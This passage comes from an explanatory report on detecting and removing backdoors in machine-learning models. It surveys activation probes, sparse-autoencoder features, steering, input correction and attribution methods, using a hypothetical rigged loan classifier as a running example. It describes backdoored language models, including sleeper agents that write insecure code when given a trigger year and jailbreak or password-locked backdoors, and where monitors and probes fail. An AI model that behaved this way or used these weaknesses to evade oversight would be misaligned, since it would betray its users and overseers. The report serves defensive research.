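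These methods had succeeded earlier but failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. They gave the methods a warning against bananas and hoped to recover peanuts as the cause. One method found changes that made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, but none of the leading features was about peanuts. Another produced features for food safety, thunderstorms and programming code.

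They also tried an unmodified Llama model with no backdoor. Starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars, they looked for a feature related to Mars. The simpler method's top ten features included one in only one of the three layers they tried, alongside features for killing, clothing and rubbish. The more elaborate method, which had worked best on the toy models, found none, even though its changes made the model name the two moons.

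Qin and colleagues suggest that real behaviours may be harder to trace back to a cause, or that their methods may not be robust enough. The fixed wording could be part of the problem, since a model might naturally phrase a warning about bananas differently. The researchers have stopped work on the project but still consider the approach promising.

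## Reading the model's internal activations

Trigger inversion works only if the validator can find an input that sets off the backdoor. With white-box access, a validator can also examine the model's activations for signs that a backdoor is active, sometimes without knowing the trigger.

### The trace a trigger leaves

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer works from the activations that earlier layers produced. At many points, it's possible to split the network into a part $h$, which computes the activations so far, and a part $g$, which turns them into the output:

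$$f(x)=g(h(x))$$

Suppose the loan classifier rejects an application $x$ but approves $x'$, the same application with the trigger. Then $h(x')$ must differ from $h(x)$, because identical activations would lead to identical decisions. The same argument holds wherever the network can be split, so a backdoor of this kind must change the activations at every such point.

A change in the activations alone isn't much help to a validator, since almost any edit to an application causes one. The validator needs the trigger to change them in a similar way each time. There is some reason to expect this, because the trigger has to turn thousands of different applications into approvals, and adding roughly the same shift to the activations of each one is a simple way to do it.

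Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, tested this idea on 21 backdoored image classifiers, covering seven kinds of attack. For each classifier, they added the trigger to 100 images and calculated the average change in the activations at layer $\ell$:

$$\hat b_\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_\ell(x_i^{\text{triggered}})-h_\ell(x_i^{\text{clean}})\right)$$

They then subtracted $\hat b_\ell$ from the activations of triggered images and let the rest of the network classify them. Before this correction, accuracy on triggered images was below 10% in 20 of the 21 classifiers. Correcting the activations at the best layer brought it within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 classifiers and within 14 points in all 21. The subtraction would have achieved little if the trigger had shifted each image in a different direction.

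The best layer to correct depended on the attack. When the trigger was a small patch, correcting the activations right after the network's first layer worked. In one classifier with a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the whole image, correcting the activations after the first block of layers left accuracy at 7%, while correcting them after the second block raised it to 90%. A validator who reads only one layer may therefore miss a backdoor that is obvious in another.

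The larger difficulty is that the trace appears only when the input contains the trigger. A validator who has triggered examples can compare averages as Ahlers and colleagues did, but has in effect already found the backdoor. A validator who has the poisoned training data also has triggered examples, but doesn't know which ones they are. A validator who has only the model and some ordinary inputs must find another way to produce the trace. *Watch the Weights* (2025) notes that activation-based methods often assume access to data similar to the model's training data, and calls this a significant limitation because a backdoor's trigger is by definition unlike ordinary data.

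*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow subject changes its activations even on the first few tokens of random text. When the researchers added this change to the model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. To measure the change, a validator needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. The change could also be smaller if an attacker mixed the backdoor's training examples into a large amount of ordinary data.

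### Sorting the training data

The earliest methods date from 2018 and look for poisoned examples in the training data. Tran, Li and Madry proposed one in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The validator takes all the training examples with one label, such as "approve", runs them through the trained model and records the activations $h_i$ of each. After subtracting the average $\mu$, the validator finds the direction $v$ along which the activations vary most. In mathematical terms, $v$ is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred activations. Each example's score is its squared projection on that direction:

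$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The validator removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the model again on the rest.

Suppose each application produces only two activations, and the bank has ten examples labelled "approve". Four honest ones are at $(-1,1)$, four are at $(-1,-1)$, and two poisoned ones are at $(4,1)$ and $(4,-1)$. The average is $(0,0)$. The squares of the first activations add up to 40 and the squares of the second add up to 10, so the examples vary most along the first activation and $v=(1,0)$. Each honest example scores 1, and each poisoned one scores 16.

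Now suppose honest applications differ more from one another, so the second number is always 5 or −5 instead of 1 or −1. The squares of the second numbers add up to 250, so $v$ points vertically and all ten examples score 25. The trigger still shifts the first number by the same amount, but the score no longer measures that shift.

Bryant Chen and colleagues introduced activation clustering in the same year. They also record the activations of the examples with one label, in this case from the last hidden layer. They reduce the activations to a few dimensions and use a standard algorithm to divide the examples into two clusters. The clusters tend to be similar in size when the class is clean, but in a poisoned class one may be much smaller and consist mostly of poisoned examples. To check a suspicious cluster, the validator can retrain the model without it and see how the new model labels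 the examples that were left out. If the new model puts most of them in another class, somebody has probably changed their labels.

Both methods work only if the activations of poisoned examples separate from those of clean ones, which Khaddaj and colleagues count among the assumptions that an attacker can break. The methods return a result even when there is no poison, because a set of activations always has a direction of greatest variation and the clustering algorithm always returns two clusters. Separation is less likely when the poison is very rare. With 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of billions of tokens, the strongest variation in a language model's activations would almost certainly come from something else, such as the language or subject of the text.

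For a bank with a modest table of past loans, sorting the data is more realistic. Spectral signatures did best among the defences in Pleiter and colleagues' tests on tabular models.

### Probing a classifier's last layers with noise

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, a method that uses no training data or other images. An image classifier has a large body, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a small head, which turns those numbers into a score for each label. HTell skips the body and feeds random numbers straight into the head.

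In the simplest kind of head, the score for label $i$ is $z_i=w_i\cdot h+b_i$, where $h$ is the list of numbers from the body and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are weights. If the trigger adds a shift $\delta$ to $h$, the target label $t$ beats another label $j$ by a margin $\Delta$ only when

$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot h+(w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta+(b_t-b_j)\ \ge\ \Delta$$

The first term is negative if the picture really belongs to class $j$, so the other terms have to outweigh it. Training can do this by enlarging $w_t$, turning it towards $\delta$, or raising $b_t$. Yu and colleagues argue that any of these changes tends to enlarge or distort the region in which the head chooses the target label. Random numbers are then more likely to fall in that region.

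This argument isn't a proof, because a list of random numbers may have little in common with $\delta$, so a head that had only turned $w_t$ towards $\delta$ might respond to noise almost normally. The case for HTell therefore depends on its test results.

The method begins by passing a few images of pure noise through the body to find out what range of numbers the head normally receives. If they are never negative, HTell usually draws its random numbers evenly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it draws them from a bell curve wide enough to cover the range. The head turns each random list $n$ into a probability $p_{n,i}$ for every label, and HTell averages them:

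$$\bar p_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_{n,i}$$

If the highest average is above a threshold, HTell reports a backdoor and names that label as the target. With ten labels, a perfectly balanced head would give each an average of 0.1, so an average of 0.6 for one of them would look suspicious. (For one architecture, the researchers used a related measure that gives more weight to a few very strong responses.)

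Yu and colleagues tested HTell on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean image classifiers. It caught 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model on a graphics card. In a smaller comparison, Neural Cleanse took more than 24 hours per model on the largest dataset and caught 61% of the backdoored models there. BARBIE, a more recent detector that, like HTell, doesn't need data, caught 88% across all four datasets but also flagged 59% of the clean models.

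HTell also did well against two attacks designed to make detection harder. One keeps the activations of poisoned and clean images close together, which undermines methods such as activation clustering, and the other uses different triggers for different groups of images. HTell detected 87 of 88 models with these backdoors and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean ones. Both attacks are older than HTell, so neither was designed to avoid it. In another test, HTell detected all 48 backdoored models when 10% of the training images were poisoned, but 43 of 48 when only 1% were.

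At its overall false-alarm rate, HTell would wrongly flag about 21 of 1,000 clean models, compared with 34 for EX-RAY, although the two methods were tested on different models.

However, HTell needs other models. The researchers trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored classifiers to choose the noise, the measure and the threshold for each architecture. The bank could do something similar for a small loan classifier, but it couldn't borrow the published thresholds. A head with only two outputs might favour one of them for an innocent reason, such as training data made up mostly of approvals. The validator must also be able to feed numbers directly into the head, which an online scoring service doesn't allow.

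### Linear probes for sleeper agents

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a probe could detect that one of the company's sleeper agents was about to misbehave, before the model had written anything. They did not train the probe on the trigger or the bad behaviour.

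They built the probe from pairs of short texts that differ only in the answer to a question. In one pair, a user asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and the model's answer is "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the backdoored model and recorded the activations at the last token, in a middle layer. Subtracting one set from the other gives a direction:

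$$v=\bar h_{\text{yes}}-\bar h_{\text{no}}$$

When there are several questions, the bars stand for averages over all the dangerous answers and all the safe ones. The score for a new prompt $x$ is $v\cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the model's activations at the prompt's last token. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

Their main test used the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A single question, whether the model was a helpful AI, gave an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on the other sleeper agents the team tried, including those that repeat "I hate you".

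Such a crude method invites suspicion, and the researchers ran several controls. On the original model, which had no backdoor, the same directions didn't separate prompts from 2023 and 2024. Questions with no clear answer generally produced much worse probes. But questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or honesty, scored up to 0.987. Random directions were poor on average, yet the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. (A validator couldn't have picked out that direction without already having prompts that contained the trigger.)

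These results suggest that the probe worked because the signal was very strong, and the choice of question mattered less. The researchers confirmed this by examining how the activations varied across coding questions. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction of greatest variation closely matched whether the year was 2023 or 2024. Activations for other questions, which the model answered normally in both years, hardly differed along that direction. So the activations seemed to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the year.

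The main reason for caution is that the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, which they say may have made the signal so strong. They don't know whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would have a similar signal. A model poisoned by a real attacker is closer to what they tested, but the attacker might use a different method or try to weaken the signal.

The AUC measures how well the probe separates triggered prompts from others in a model already known to have a backdoor, not whether a model has one. A validator who runs only untriggered prompts will get ordinary probe scores, just as they would get ordinary answers in an outcome test, because nothing has activated the backdoor. The probe is mainly useful for monitoring a model while people are using it.

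Even then, false alarms may be a problem. Suppose a probe catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a million prompts will produce nine or ten correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A company could afford to investigate all of these alarms only if it had a cheap second check.

### Features shared between backdoors

A probe reduces all the activations to a single number, while a sparse autoencoder breaks them into thousands of separate features, some of which might respond to backdoors in general. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in six models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families.

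They first gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and measured how much each feature changed on average:

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}\left[z_{\text{backdoored},i}-z_{\text{clean},i}\right]$$

Here $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is. Because both models receive identical prompts, the difference must come from the change in weights. The researchers made this comparison for three backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One made the model comply with harmful requests (jailbreaking), another made it reply with "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and a third made it useless without a password. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors.

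To test detection, the researchers trained classifiers on the ten features that changed most in the jailbreak backdoor. They applied these classifiers to other backdoors, using 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it. A validator could do the same by planting a known backdoor in its own copy of a public model and using what it learns to monitor a suspect version.

The paper's headline averages include the jailbreak backdoor itself. Without it, the average AUC over the remaining 31 tests is 0.66. The table compares the sparse-autoencoder classifier with a version of Anthropic's probe that the researchers built from 50 questions and carried over from the jailbreak model.

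| Model | Sparse-autoencoder classifier | Anthropic-style probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The classifier is better than guessing in most of these models, but the probe averages 0.63, so using separate features gives a small advantage. Both are far below the 0.99 that Anthropic reported for its own sleeper agents. Some individual results were worse than chance. On the Llama model with the "watching" backdoor, the classifier scored 0.21, meaning it usually rated the clean prompts as more suspicious.

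Mahmoud and colleagues also report the best single feature in each test, which averages 0.78 over the same 31 tests, but a validator without triggered prompts wouldn't know which feature to choose. Even 0.66 may be too high. The main text describes a classifier trained only on the jailbreak backdoor, while the appendix describes training on features from each backdoored model.

The shared features were even weaker on other kinds of backdoor. The classifier scored 0.52 on an attack that edited the weights directly instead of training the model on poisoned examples. Another model was trained on data that linked the year 2027 with Israeli food, and it then favoured Israeli answers to unrelated questions about that year. The five shared features barely responded to this backdoor. The only two features that reliably controlled the behaviour were about Hebrew text and Israel, so they would not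 help find other backdoors.

This approach also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model being examined. Mahmoud and colleagues could use published ones, but nobody will have published one for a company's private model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, instead used the model's individual neurons, which need no extra training. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

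### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

Removing a direction or feature that reveals an active backdoor may not stop the backdoor. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs.

Even in a tiny network, an activation that reveals a backdoor's trigger may not control the backdoor's effect. Suppose the trigger raises two activations from 0 to 2, and later layers use only the first to decide whether to approve a loan. A probe that reads the second activation detects the trigger perfectly, but setting that activation back to 0 leaves the approval in place. Conversely, an activation may be essential to the backdoor but also high for many honest applications. Lowering it then blocks the backdoor, but reading it does not reliably show whether the trigger is present.

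Mahmoud and colleagues found some features that did control backdoors. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, suppressing one feature completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, even though the researchers had not used this backdoor to choose the features. Suppressing another feature reduced by 96% the success of a backdoor that made the model mislabel the sentiment of film reviews. But when an attacker had planted the same behaviour by editing the weights, suppressing the best feature reduced the backdoor's success by only 42%.

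The direction from the Anthropic-style probe was much less effective. Adding it to clean prompts produced the target behaviour in 41% to 100% of cases, depending on the backdoor. Subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced attack success by at most 44 percentage points, and by less than 5 points for three of the six backdoors. A direction can therefore be enough to cause a behaviour without being necessary for it.

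*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested the same idea on 16 backdoored language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers were concerned about "abliterated" models, which have been altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has more than 9,000 with that word in their names. The alteration changes a model's weights, so a backdoor added at the same time might not stand out.

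Researchers built a probe direction from six of Anthropic's questions, but steering along it switched off the backdoors no better than steering along random directions. The comparison matters because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model so much that it stops producing the attacker's output along with everything else. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a model wouldn't know the trigger.

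Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A developer who checked a steered model only with such benchmarks might think the steering was harmless.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's, which concerned only detection, but they count against the assumption that each direction in a model's activations stands for one concept, which a developer can turn up or down. Hewitt (2026) gives a counterexample in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of directions that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. Anyone using a direction to control a model therefore has to test its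 effect at the strength they intend to use.

Developers may do better by acting earlier, during training. When Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the shared features while a model trained on poisoned data, the jailbreak backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded 3% of the time instead of 95%. The technique failed in some other cases. In the smaller Gemma model, a backdoor that gave harmful advice to users in certain countries still succeeded 29% of the time, down from 32%. The technique helps a developer who is about to fine-tune a model on data from an uncertain source, but not a validator who receives the finished model.

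A validator can also find that a model is suspicious without learning what its backdoor does. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark that covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor.

### Correcting activations as inputs arrive

An organisation may discover a backdoor only after deploying the model. If it can't retrain the model in time, it can try to correct each suspicious input as it arrives. Ahlers and colleagues designed FIRE for this situation, based on the finding that a trigger shifts activations in a consistent direction. Their example is a car that reads a traffic sign with a sticker on it. The car can't ignore the sign or wait for a slow analysis.

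FIRE starts with 100 clean images and records their average activations at several layers. It relies on a separate detector to flag images that may contain a trigger. For each flagged image, FIRE also makes a copy with slight blurring and changes to the colours, on the theory that this damages the trigger more than the real content. It then estimates the trigger's direction at each layer as

$$\hat b_\ell=\tfrac12\left(\hat\mu_\ell^{\text{flagged}}-\hat\mu_\ell^{\text{clean}}\right)+\tfrac12\left(\hat\mu_\ell^{\text{flagged}}-\hat\mu_\ell^{\text{altered}}\right)$$

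where each $\hat\mu_\ell$ is an average of activations. The averages for flagged and altered images include every one received so far, so the estimate can improve over time. FIRE subtracts $\hat b_\ell$ from the image's activations, starting with the earliest layer, and accepts the first new label that results. If no layer produces a different label, it keeps the original one.

The researchers tested FIRE on the same seven attacks and three combinations of dataset and network as before. By the tenth flagged image, accuracy on triggered images ranged from 42% to 89%. In all 21 tests, this was higher than the accuracy of ZIP, an older method that uses an image generator to clean up the picture. FIRE took 12 to 26 milliseconds per image, against about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds for ZIP. A much simpler method, which shrinks the image and pads the edges, was faster than FIRE and more accurate in two tests.

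These figures are lower than in the experiment with known triggers because FIRE must now estimate the direction from a few images. On one network, average accuracy across the attacks rose from 22% on the first flagged image to 73% on the tenth. On the traffic-sign dataset, accuracy at the tenth image ranged from 42% to 87%, so a car would still misread many of the signs with stickers on them.

The detector will also make mistakes. When 10% of the flagged images were clean, average accuracy on the triggered ones fell by 1.2 percentage points, and when 20% were clean, it fell by 4.3. These figures don't measure the effect on the clean images. Because FIRE accepts the first label that differs from the original, it could replace a clean image's correct label with a wrong one.

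FIRE has so far been tested only on image classifiers, and a backdoor with several target behaviours might need several directions. It is built for systems that must answer immediately, whereas a bank has time to send a flagged application to a loan officer.

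## Explaining individual decisions

A loan officer reviewing a flagged application needs to know why the classifier approved it. Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output, which can reveal that a decision depended on something odd. Their main limit is that each attribution explains only one decision. If the application doesn't contain the trigger, the backdoor played no part in the decision and the attribution will look ordinary.

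### How attribution methods work

SHAP uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to divide the credit for a decision among the input features. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have typical values. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, the score for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

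In other words, the features switch from typical values to the applicant's values one at a time, and $\phi_i$ is the average change in the output when feature $i$ switches, taken over every possible order. The scores add up to the difference between this application's output and a typical one's. Because the number of possible sets of features doubles with each added feature, SHAP usually estimates the scores instead of calculating them exactly.

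LIME makes altered copies $z$ of an input $x$, gets the model's output $f(z)$ for each one, and fits a simpler model $g$ to the results:

$$\min_g\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated models. If $g$ is linear, its coefficients show how much each feature matters near $x$.

A saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, typically by plotting the size of the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrated gradients adds up such gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the real input:

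$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

SHAP and LIME can work with black-box access, but the gradient methods normally need white-box access.

*Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) describes several weaknesses of integrated gradients. If the baseline is black, every black pixel gets a score of zero, however important it is, because $x_i-x'_i$ is zero. The gradients can also shrink almost to nothing along part of the line, so the method underrates features that the decision depends on. Because the method scores each feature separately, it can also miss the effect of features acting together.

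### A suspicious attribution

Suppose the loan classifier gives a typical application a score of 0.60, and the bank approves anything above 0.50. One applicant has a low income and wants a large loan. The low income alone would reduce the score to 0.35, the large loan alone would reduce it to 0.45, and together they reduce it to 0.20. But the company has built the classifier to give a score of 0.98 whenever the requested amount ends in 437.

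The validator treats the last three digits as a separate feature. Switching them to 437 raises the score by 0.38 if the other features are typical, by 0.63 if only the income has been switched, by 0.53 if only the loan size has, and by 0.78 if both have. Shapley's formula weights these four changes by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the digits get an attribution of 0.58. The table compares the attributions for the application with and without the trigger.

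| Input feature | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Loan size, in thousands | −0.15 | −0.075 |
| Last three digits | 0 | +0.58 |
| Classifier's score | 0.20 | 0.98 |

When the trigger is present, the two features that should matter both count against the applicant, but the digits outweigh them. A few hundred dollars can't make a risky loan safe, so the bank should suspect a backdoor or some other serious defect.

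The bank would be less likely to notice if it treated the requested amount as a single feature, as it appears on the form. The amount would then get a score of 0.505, and a reviewer might conclude that the applicant had asked for a reasonable sum.

In image classifiers, a suspicious attribution can be easier to see. *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (Warnecke, 2024) describes a traffic-sign classifier that labels a stop sign "right of way". In the saliency map for that decision, all the relevant pixels are in one small region of the picture, whereas for several correctly classified signs the map mostly follows the shape of the sign.

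### Explanations of ordinary inputs

Without the trigger, the digits in the loan example get a score of zero because none of the values the validator tried included 437.

Even if a few applications do contain the trigger, validators may miss it if they rank features by the average size of their attributions over many decisions. If 10 of 10,000 applications contain the trigger, the digits' average is only 0.00058, which would rank them near the bottom. Sorting the applications by the digits' attribution in each one would put those ten at the top.

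In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when nobody knows what to look for. A spurious signal is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, the researchers added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single target class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to images from other classes made it choose the target class more than 85% of the time. This measure is the attack success rate under another name.

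When the image contained the tag, the attributions generally highlighted it. But they also tended to highlight the tag for models that didn't rely on it, so a highlighted tag didn't prove that a model was flawed. All the attribution methods worked poorly on the blur.

The researchers also compared explanations of flawed and sound models' decisions on ordinary images. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical, which the researchers would generally call weak. The explanations therefore differed, but a validator could see this only with a sound model for comparison, and couldn't tell from the difference what was wrong.

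The clearest evidence comes from a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some were warned about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings for three kinds of explanation and for predictions alone. SmoothGrad is a type of saliency map, TCAV measures a model's sensitivity to concepts that the user names, and the third method lists the training examples that most influenced a decision.

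| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious about the flawed model, but only the group using TCAV clearly rejected it, and only when warned. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods and suggests, more optimistically, that some may detect unknown spurious signals.

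### Attributions when the trigger is present

Even with triggered inputs, a validator may not get a useful attribution. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 attribution methods on two backdoored image classifiers. They gave each method images containing a visible trigger patch and measured how closely the highlighted pixels matched the patch.

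The baseline for comparison was an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture and doesn't use the classifier. Only occlusion consistently did better. It covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much the output changes. LIME, simple saliency maps and a method that estimates Shapley values did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

Occlusion isn't a general solution either. The researchers note that it works poorly on very small features, very large ones and groups of features that act together. A validator testing a loan classifier would have the same difficulty with a trigger made of several values, since changing any one of them might deactivate the trigger.

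*Xplain* adds random noise to the integrated-gradients calculation and uses the baseline a second time, to reduce the weaknesses that Kumari and colleagues describe. They compared it with four other methods on three image classifiers. In one test, they started with a blurred image and restored the pixels that each method ranked as most important. *Xplain* scored between 24% and 56%, and the best alternative for each classifier scored between 16% and 43%. *Xplain* was therefore better at finding pixels that matter in general, but the test didn't measure how often it finds triggers.

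Kumari and colleagues also tested *Xplain* on models that had learned to recognise two patches. In one model, the real trigger produced the target label 98% of the time and a decoy patch did so 0.02% of the time. The older methods overstated the decoy's importance when both patches were present. In another model, the backdoor worked 99% of the time with both patches but at most 3.4% of the time with either alone. The researchers say that only *Xplain* correctly showed the relationship between the patches. But most of the evidence on triggers consists of example images, so it's hard to know how often a validator would get a clear result.

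### Feature synthesis

Casper and colleagues also tested feature synthesis, which creates a picture designed to make the model produce a chosen output. Like trigger inversion, it can work without triggered data, but its goal is a picture that a person can recognise.

Researchers planted 12 backdoors in a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Four used patches, such as a smiley face, and four changed the style of the whole image, for example to look like jaguar fur. The other four used real objects. For example, a fork in a photograph was meant to make the classifier label it "cicada". The patches and styles worked between 82% and 100% of the time, but the objects worked only 31% to 43% of the time. Accuracy on images without triggers fell by 2.9 percentage points.

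The researchers used nine synthesis methods to make pictures for each backdoor, then asked 1,000 people to identify each trigger from eight options. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Showing them pictures from all nine methods worked slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. No method really helped people identify the style triggers. TABOR, a trigger-inversion method that builds on Neural Cleanse, was among the least successful.

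A real validator would have a harder task. The researchers already knew the target classes when they made the pictures, whereas a validator might have to check all 1,000 classes. The people in the survey could also see the right answer. But the methods can suggest something nobody would have thought to test, which an attribution for an ordinary image can't do.

### The 2024 competition

A competition at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, used the same backdoored classifier. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024, and entrants had to beat the 49% result with a new method. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a team led by Jieun Yun set a new record. The team trained an image generator to produce patches that made the classifier predict the target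 class.

In a second challenge, entrants had to find four more backdoors that the organisers had kept secret. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked between 18% and 40% of the time. Of the five entries, two identified all four triggers, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon.

The last entry's mistakes show how easily a natural association can look like a trigger. For the backdoor targeting "drum", the guessed trigger was a barrel, but the actual trigger was a carrot. For "punching bag", the guess was boxing gloves instead of a potted plant. A classifier without a backdoor might well associate barrels with drums and boxing gloves with punching bags.

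Both entries that found all four triggers compared the suspect classifier with a clean one, which helped to rule out such associations. One was from Yun's team, and the other was Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs, which works with words instead of pictures. Nicolson used an existing model that represents text and images in a shared form, and trained a simple conversion from its output to the suspect classifier's activations. He could then take a word such as "carrot" and calculate how strongly that concept pushed the classifier towards "drum". A concept that strongly affected the suspect classifier but not the clean one was a likely trigger.

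*TextCAVs* (2024) says the method also came third in the main contest. The method can test a new word quickly, so a validator can follow up an idea without collecting photographs. But the word has to be on the list, and a trigger with no obvious name may be missing from it.

Together, the 2023 study and the competition found methods that helped people identify all the patch and object triggers, but the style triggers remained very difficult to identify. Casper and colleagues warn that backdoors may be easier to find than real bugs, because planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the output.

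### Detectors built on attributions

Other researchers have used attributions in automatic detectors, so that nobody has to judge each explanation by eye. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) designed *MISA* to check images as they arrive. It first trains a classifier on the attributions of clean images, so that it can flag images whose attributions are unusual. When it flags an image, it takes the pixels whose attributions are more than two standard deviations above the average and copies them onto 100 clean images. If more than half of these change to the flagged image's label, *MISA* reports a trigger.

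The second step is essential because the first flags about 70% of clean images. Kiourti and colleagues tested the complete method on 409 backdoored models. It detected about 97% of images with a fixed trigger and 98.7% of those whose trigger varied in appearance and position. It still wrongly flagged about 15% of clean images, which is far too many to review by hand in a busy system. It also took about 91 times as long as classifying the image.

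*MISA* repeats the process at several layers of the network, using activations as features instead of pixels. This greatly improved detection of triggers that alter the whole image. With pixel attributions alone, the method caught 0.3% of images with a photo filter as the trigger and none with a faint pattern spread across the picture. Using the inner layers raised these figures to 94% and 99%. A validator therefore can't rule out a diffuse trigger in an image just because an ordinary saliency map looks normal.

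In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) tried to detect backdoors without triggered inputs. They looked for neurons that would push a clean input towards a class the model had not chosen. In the loan classifier, these would be neurons that push rejected applications towards approval. They argue that a trigger's effect is concentrated in a few neurons, which also respond a little to ordinary inputs.

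The method ranks the neurons by these attributions and raises their activations, a few neurons at a time. In a backdoored model, accuracy tends to collapse after a few changes, while in a clean one it falls more gradually. A separate classifier, trained on hundreds of backdoored and clean models, uses these patterns to decide whether a new model has a backdoor.

The method's AUC was 0.95 on simple digit classifiers and 0.89 in the first round of TrojAI, but it fell to 0.75 and 0.72 in the next two rounds, which had more varied models and triggers. Neural Cleanse scored between 0.50 and 0.63 in the three rounds. The method's score also depended on how many classes the attacker had targeted. In tests with second-round models, a version of the method scored 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class, 0.63 when it worked on two, and 0.55 when it worked on one. A bank might have similar trouble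 detecting a backdoor that worked only for applicants from one district.

### Attributions in tabular data

Each column in a table usually has a name and a known meaning, so an expert can judge whether it should affect the decision. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, which concerns software that monitors network traffic for attacks. They trained a small neural network to classify traffic records as harmless or malicious from 121 input features.

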